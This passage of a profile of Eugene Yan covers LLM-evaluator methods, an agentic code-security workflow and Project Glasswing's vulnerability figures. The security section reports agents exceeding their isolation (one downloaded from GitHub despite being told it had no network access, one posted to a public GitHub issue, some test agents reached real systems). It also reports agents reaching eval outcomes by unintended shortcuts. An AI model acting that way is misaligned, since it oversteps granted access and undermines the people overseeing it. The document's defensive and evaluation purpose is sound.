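One response was that the advice is obvious. Changelog's *The first rule of X* points out that "start without X" works just as well for Kubernetes and many other things. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but Yan's reasons about labels and baselines are specific to machine learning.

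A more serious objection is Google's third rule, that a complicated set of hand-written rules becomes impossible to maintain and a model is easier to update. Yan quotes the rule and suggests switching to a model when, for example, a team can no longer change its 195 rules without breaking something. By then, however, the team has already suffered from waiting too long, and he admits that the right moment is hard to pinpoint.

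Language models have since weakened his first premise. A team can now use a language model to sort products by following written instructions, with no training data of its own, but the team still needs labelled examples to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Learning from successful practitioners

Three experienced people recommend starting without machine learning, but their agreement doesn't prove that the advice is right. Laiacano's remark that everybody gives this advice suggests that they may also be repeating a custom. Even if 80% of successful projects had started with simple rules, 80% of failed projects might have too, in which case the rules might have made no difference. ApplyingML has no comparable sample of failures.

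Interviews and case reports are better at revealing problems than at supporting general conclusions. A single honest account can show that sellers sometimes mislabel products on purpose and explain why, but it cannot show how common this is or whether one team's solution would work elsewhere. The articles in applied-ml are also selective, because companies choose what to publish and have little reason to advertise failures. ApplyingML's contributors may be similarly reluctant to discuss failures, since they answer under their own names, often while working for the company they are describing.

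Researchers can choose their interviewees more deliberately. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who worked on applications including chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. They describe the work as a loop of collecting and labelling data, experimenting, testing a model in several stages of release, and watching for declines in performance. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) covers 17 people whom a collection of well-known names could easily miss. Its themes include the limited usefulness of explaining a model's decisions and large technology companies' control over access. Both studies draw on a wider range of workplaces than three well-known technology companies, but interviews alone cannot show which habits lead to success.

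## Evaluating language models and the move to Anthropic

At Amazon, Yan worked on language-model products for summarisation, translation and question answering, according to his AI Engineer conference profile. Their mistakes can be hard to spot. A fluent summary can include a claim that the original doesn't support, a translation can drop a "not", and an answer about a novel can be true of the film adaptation but not of the book.

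The profile lists some checks that Yan prefers to general benchmark scores. If a model writes a database query, the team should run the query. If it extracts data, the team should confirm that the format is valid, and if it summarises a document, the team should compare each sentence with the source. The first two checks are easy to automate, but the third is much harder because it takes judgement.

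Yan also built AI Reading Club, a prototype that helps people get more out of a book as they read. He thought uploading a PDF to a chatbot distracted from the book. Yan reports that the prototype is now available in the Kindle iOS app, which suggests that Amazon found it useful, but he gives no figures for how many readers use it or how often it makes mistakes.

### The three-step product eval

Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, from November 2025, describes a procedure he was tired of repeating to people. A team labels some examples, builds an LLM-evaluator (a language model that grades another model's output) that agrees with the labels, and reruns the evaluator after each change to the product.

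The labels are pass or fail for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. For subjective ones, such as which of two summaries is more concise, annotators pick a winner or declare a tie. Yan avoids scores from 1 to 5 because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4. Managers sometimes ask for such scores so that they can move the pass mark later, but he has never seen a manager move it.

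Yan recommends at least 200 examples, including 50 to 100 failures. To get enough failures, he gives the task to a smaller, weaker model and collects its natural mistakes. Many teams instead ask a strong model to write bad output on purpose, but he finds the resulting mistakes either more glaring or more subtle than real ones.

The team then writes instructions for the evaluator and revises them until its verdicts match the labels. Yan suggests using three quarters of the examples for this and keeping the rest for a final test. Otherwise the instructions could overfit, as his first ranking model at Lazada did. When the evaluator compares two outputs, Yan runs it twice, swapping their order the second time, in case it favours whichever comes first. If the verdict changes, he counts the result as a tie.

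Yan judges the evaluator by its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, and its recall, the share of bad outputs that it flags. If 20 of 100 summaries are bad and an evaluator flags 25, of which 15 are bad, its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its accuracy is 85%, because it classifies 15 bad summaries and 70 good ones correctly, but an evaluator that flagged nothing would still be 80% accurate.

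Yan also uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Here the observed agreement is 0.85 and the chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, so kappa is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. An evaluator that flags nothing has a kappa of zero. Yan describes 0.4 to 0.6 as substantial agreement, though the usual scale calls it moderate.

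When managers demand 90% accuracy, Yan reminds them that people rarely achieve it. In his experience, human annotators often agree at a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.3, and tired ones can miss half the defects. Human performance is a fair standard for an evaluator that replaces human reviewers, but such low agreement also casts doubt on the labels, because an evaluator that matches one annotator's view of what makes a summary bad may not match another's.

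In the third step, the team runs its evaluators whenever it changes the model, the instructions or how the product looks up documents. Yan's example is a product that must have a defect rate below 5%. If 3% of 200 outputs are defective, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the team cannot be confident that the product meets the requirement. If 3% of 400 outputs are defective, the upper end falls to 4.7% and the product passes.

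This interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the evaluator's mistakes, which can matter more. The evaluator in the invented case wrongly flagged 10 of 80 good summaries. If it had the same error rates on a product with 3% bad summaries, it would flag about 14% of all summaries, and only about one in six of those would be bad. The product would seem to fail the 5% requirement no matter how large the sample was. A test set with many failures, as Yan recommends, is good for measuring recall but can make precision look much better than it will be in use.

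### Single-criterion evaluators and the development process

Yan advises against asking one evaluator to judge faithfulness, relevance, conciseness and tone together. He calls this a "God Evaluator" and has never seen one work well. When it disagrees with human annotators, the team cannot easily tell which criterion caused the disagreement. With separate evaluators, the team can block a release that fails on faithfulness and treat conciseness as something to improve over time.

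Yan suggests combining the results with a simple rule, such as passing an output only if every evaluator passes it. False alarms add up under this rule. If each of four evaluators wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and their mistakes are independent, the combined test fails about 19% of good outputs.

Yan built an app, AlignEval, around the same steps, which he summarises as labelling the data, building and evaluating an LLM-evaluator, and optimising it against the labels. But in another post, *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product—Fixing Your Process Will*, he argues that a better evaluator isn't enough. He recommends a process of applying the scientific method, using evals to guide development, and monitoring the model's output.

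An evaluator can show that 10% of a product's answers are unfaithful, but somebody still has to read those answers, form a hypothesis about the cause, change something and test the result. If the product keeps looking up the wrong page, a better evaluator will only count the bad answers more accurately.

As evidence that evals are worth the effort, Yan describes a team that spent about four weeks building them while its managers worried about the delay. In the next two weeks, the team ran dozens of experiments and had a working product, and it ran a few hundred more experiments over the following months. He argues that this would have been impossible if people had needed to label the output after every change. That is plausible for the number of experiments, though he has no similar team without evals for comparison.

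### Anthropic and the code-security workflow

Yan joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in 2026. In his year-end review from December 2025, he wrote that he was enjoying the wider scope that came with his promotion at Amazon, and he did not mention leaving. Neither the short biography on his website nor his conference profile gives a reason for the move. Yan describes his job as helping to build "safe, reliable AI systems that scale" and connecting "the field and the frontier".

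His published work there is mostly about computer security. He spent several months helping security teams use Claude to find and fix vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. He and Henna Dattani described the method in a guide for Anthropic, and traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全* includes the guide's English text. Yan (2026) presented the method at a conference in *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, where he called himself a non-security engineer.

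Language models can now search code for flaws much faster than people can confirm and repair them. The guide therefore recommends an agent harness, the tools, instructions and control software that let a model carry out a task in many steps, for the whole job and not just the search. It has six steps:

1. Threat model: the team records what it must protect, who can reach it and which inputs it trusts. A language model can draft this from the code and past fixes, and then interview someone who knows the system.
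2. Sandbox: the team builds an isolated copy of the system, without passwords or open internet access, where agents can test suspected flaws safely.
3. Discovery: agents look for anything that might be a flaw. This step aims for recall.
4. Verification: a separate agent assumes that each report is false and tries to disprove it. This step aims for precision.
5. Triage: the team merges duplicates and ranks the remaining flaws by how likely and how harmful an attack would be.
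6. Patching: an agent writes a fix and checks that the flaw is gone and the software still works. Another agent looks for gaps in the fix, and a person approves it.

Anthropic assigned discovery and verification to separate agents after agents that did both had discarded real flaws. The verifier sees the report and the code but not the first agent's reasoning, which it might simply accept. Where possible, the verifier must also demonstrate the flaw in the sandbox. A successful demonstration is much stronger evidence than a second model's opinion, though a failed attempt doesn't prove the report was wrong.

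Demonstrating a flaw doesn't prove that it matters. One team's findings were reproducible, but 40% were counted as false positives because the developers did not consider them threats to their system. In Yan's invented example, an agent rates a flaw in an order-lookup service as high impact and high likelihood. A human reviewer lowers the likelihood because a firewall blocks the attack and only internal staff can reach the service. Neither fact is in the code, so the team adds both to the threat model for the next scan.

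In the talk, Yan says that several teams reached a true-positive rate of 90% with a well-documented threat model. The guide attributes the figure to one team, which found that 90% of its model's findings were exploitable when the threat model was well defined. The comparison was not controlled, and well-documented systems may differ in other ways. The figure measures precision, so it does not show how many flaws the model missed.

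The guide also describes two mild isolation failures. One team told a model it had no network access, but the model found it could download from GitHub. Another team's agent replied to a public GitHub issue during a scan. Later in 2026, agents being tested at AI companies got out of their test environments and reached real systems.

### Project Glasswing's figures

Yan presents the talk as lessons from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to help about 50 partners secure important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

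Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of candidate vulnerabilities in that scan as of May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how many the company had reported to the software's maintainers and how many they had fixed. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the counts:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
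| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream (fixed by the maintainers) | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November candidates include findings from other Claude models. "Patched upstream" means that maintainers have released a fix, not that users have installed it.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May: many reports were recent, some fixes had gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By November, the share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, which supports the first reason, but almost 4,500 flaws still had no known fix.

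Progress is faster when organisations repair their own code. In the talk, Yan cites Mozilla, which fixed roughly 400 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 20 a month in 2025. According to the conference website's write-up, Mozilla's own count was 423, including 271 that Mythos Preview found. These fixes are better evidence of the model's usefulness than the candidate counts, because Mozilla's engineers thought the bugs were worth fixing.

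Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings by November and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because they fall outside the project's threat model. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

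The security writer Bruce Schneier thought something was "fishy" about the May data and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the lack of detail and to how few flaws maintainers had patched. Garrity (2026) checked more closely in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months into the project. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but its public ledger of individual findings showed only 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain part of the gap.

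Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's records. The gap is consistent with a warning in Yan and Dattani's guide that models rate severity too high when they lack information about a system's other defences.

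### Tests of cybersecurity agents

The workflow tests whether a particular flaw is real. A cybersecurity eval tests how capable an agent is, and so whether it could help defenders or make attackers more dangerous. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, finds the same four components in a range of benchmarks:

- A sandboxed target, so that the agent works on a realistic system without harming a live one.
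- Inputs that set the difficulty. A test is harder if the agent gets only the code than if it also gets a description of the flaw.
- Tools of the kind that a security engineer would use.
- A grader, which usually applies a fixed rule instead of asking another model for its opinion.

Most of these graders check the outcome rather than the method, because an agent can solve the problem in many ways. But an agent can reach the right outcome by an unintended shortcut, so Yan suggests automated reviews of the transcript as well. He also suggests partial credit, because all-or-nothing grading gives an agent that finds the flaw but gets no further the same zero as one that finds nothing.

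A benchmark can be faulty even when its grader follows a fixed rule. Yan's later post, *Lessons from 12 Evals*, covers bugs in benchmarks and what to measure instead.

### Delegation and verification

Yan applies the same ideas to his own use of AI. In *How to Work and Compound with AI* (May 2026), he encourages people to give models larger tasks as the models improve, but warns that "you can't delegate what you can't verify." The person delegating has to define success before the work starts.

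He describes verification as a ladder, with quick automatic checks, such as code formatting, at the bottom and checks that need judgement, such as evals and reviews by a language model, further up. He recommends catching each error as low on the ladder as possible. For long tasks, he has a second model compare the first one's recent work with the original instructions. The second model often checks whether the first is doing the task correctly, and occasionally whether it is doing the right task.

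Yan typically runs three to six sessions at once and says his bottleneck is now writing clear specifications and reviewing the results. He went through about 2,500 of his past messages to models and found that a sizeable share contained phrases such as "did you check" and "still wrong", which he takes as signs of missing instructions or checks.

His public comments on safety are similarly practical and concern isolating agents, testing their work and fixing flaws before attackers find them. In these works, he takes no position on how governments should regulate AI or whether developers can keep more capable systems under control. Anthropic's positions on those questions are not evidence of his.

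Yan still wants a person to make the final decision on security patches because, according to the guide, generated patches can fix a symptom instead of its cause, or block legitimate use. One team's patches tended to be so restrictive that they cut the software's connections to other services. Yan said in the talk that he did not know of many companies that had fully automated patch review.
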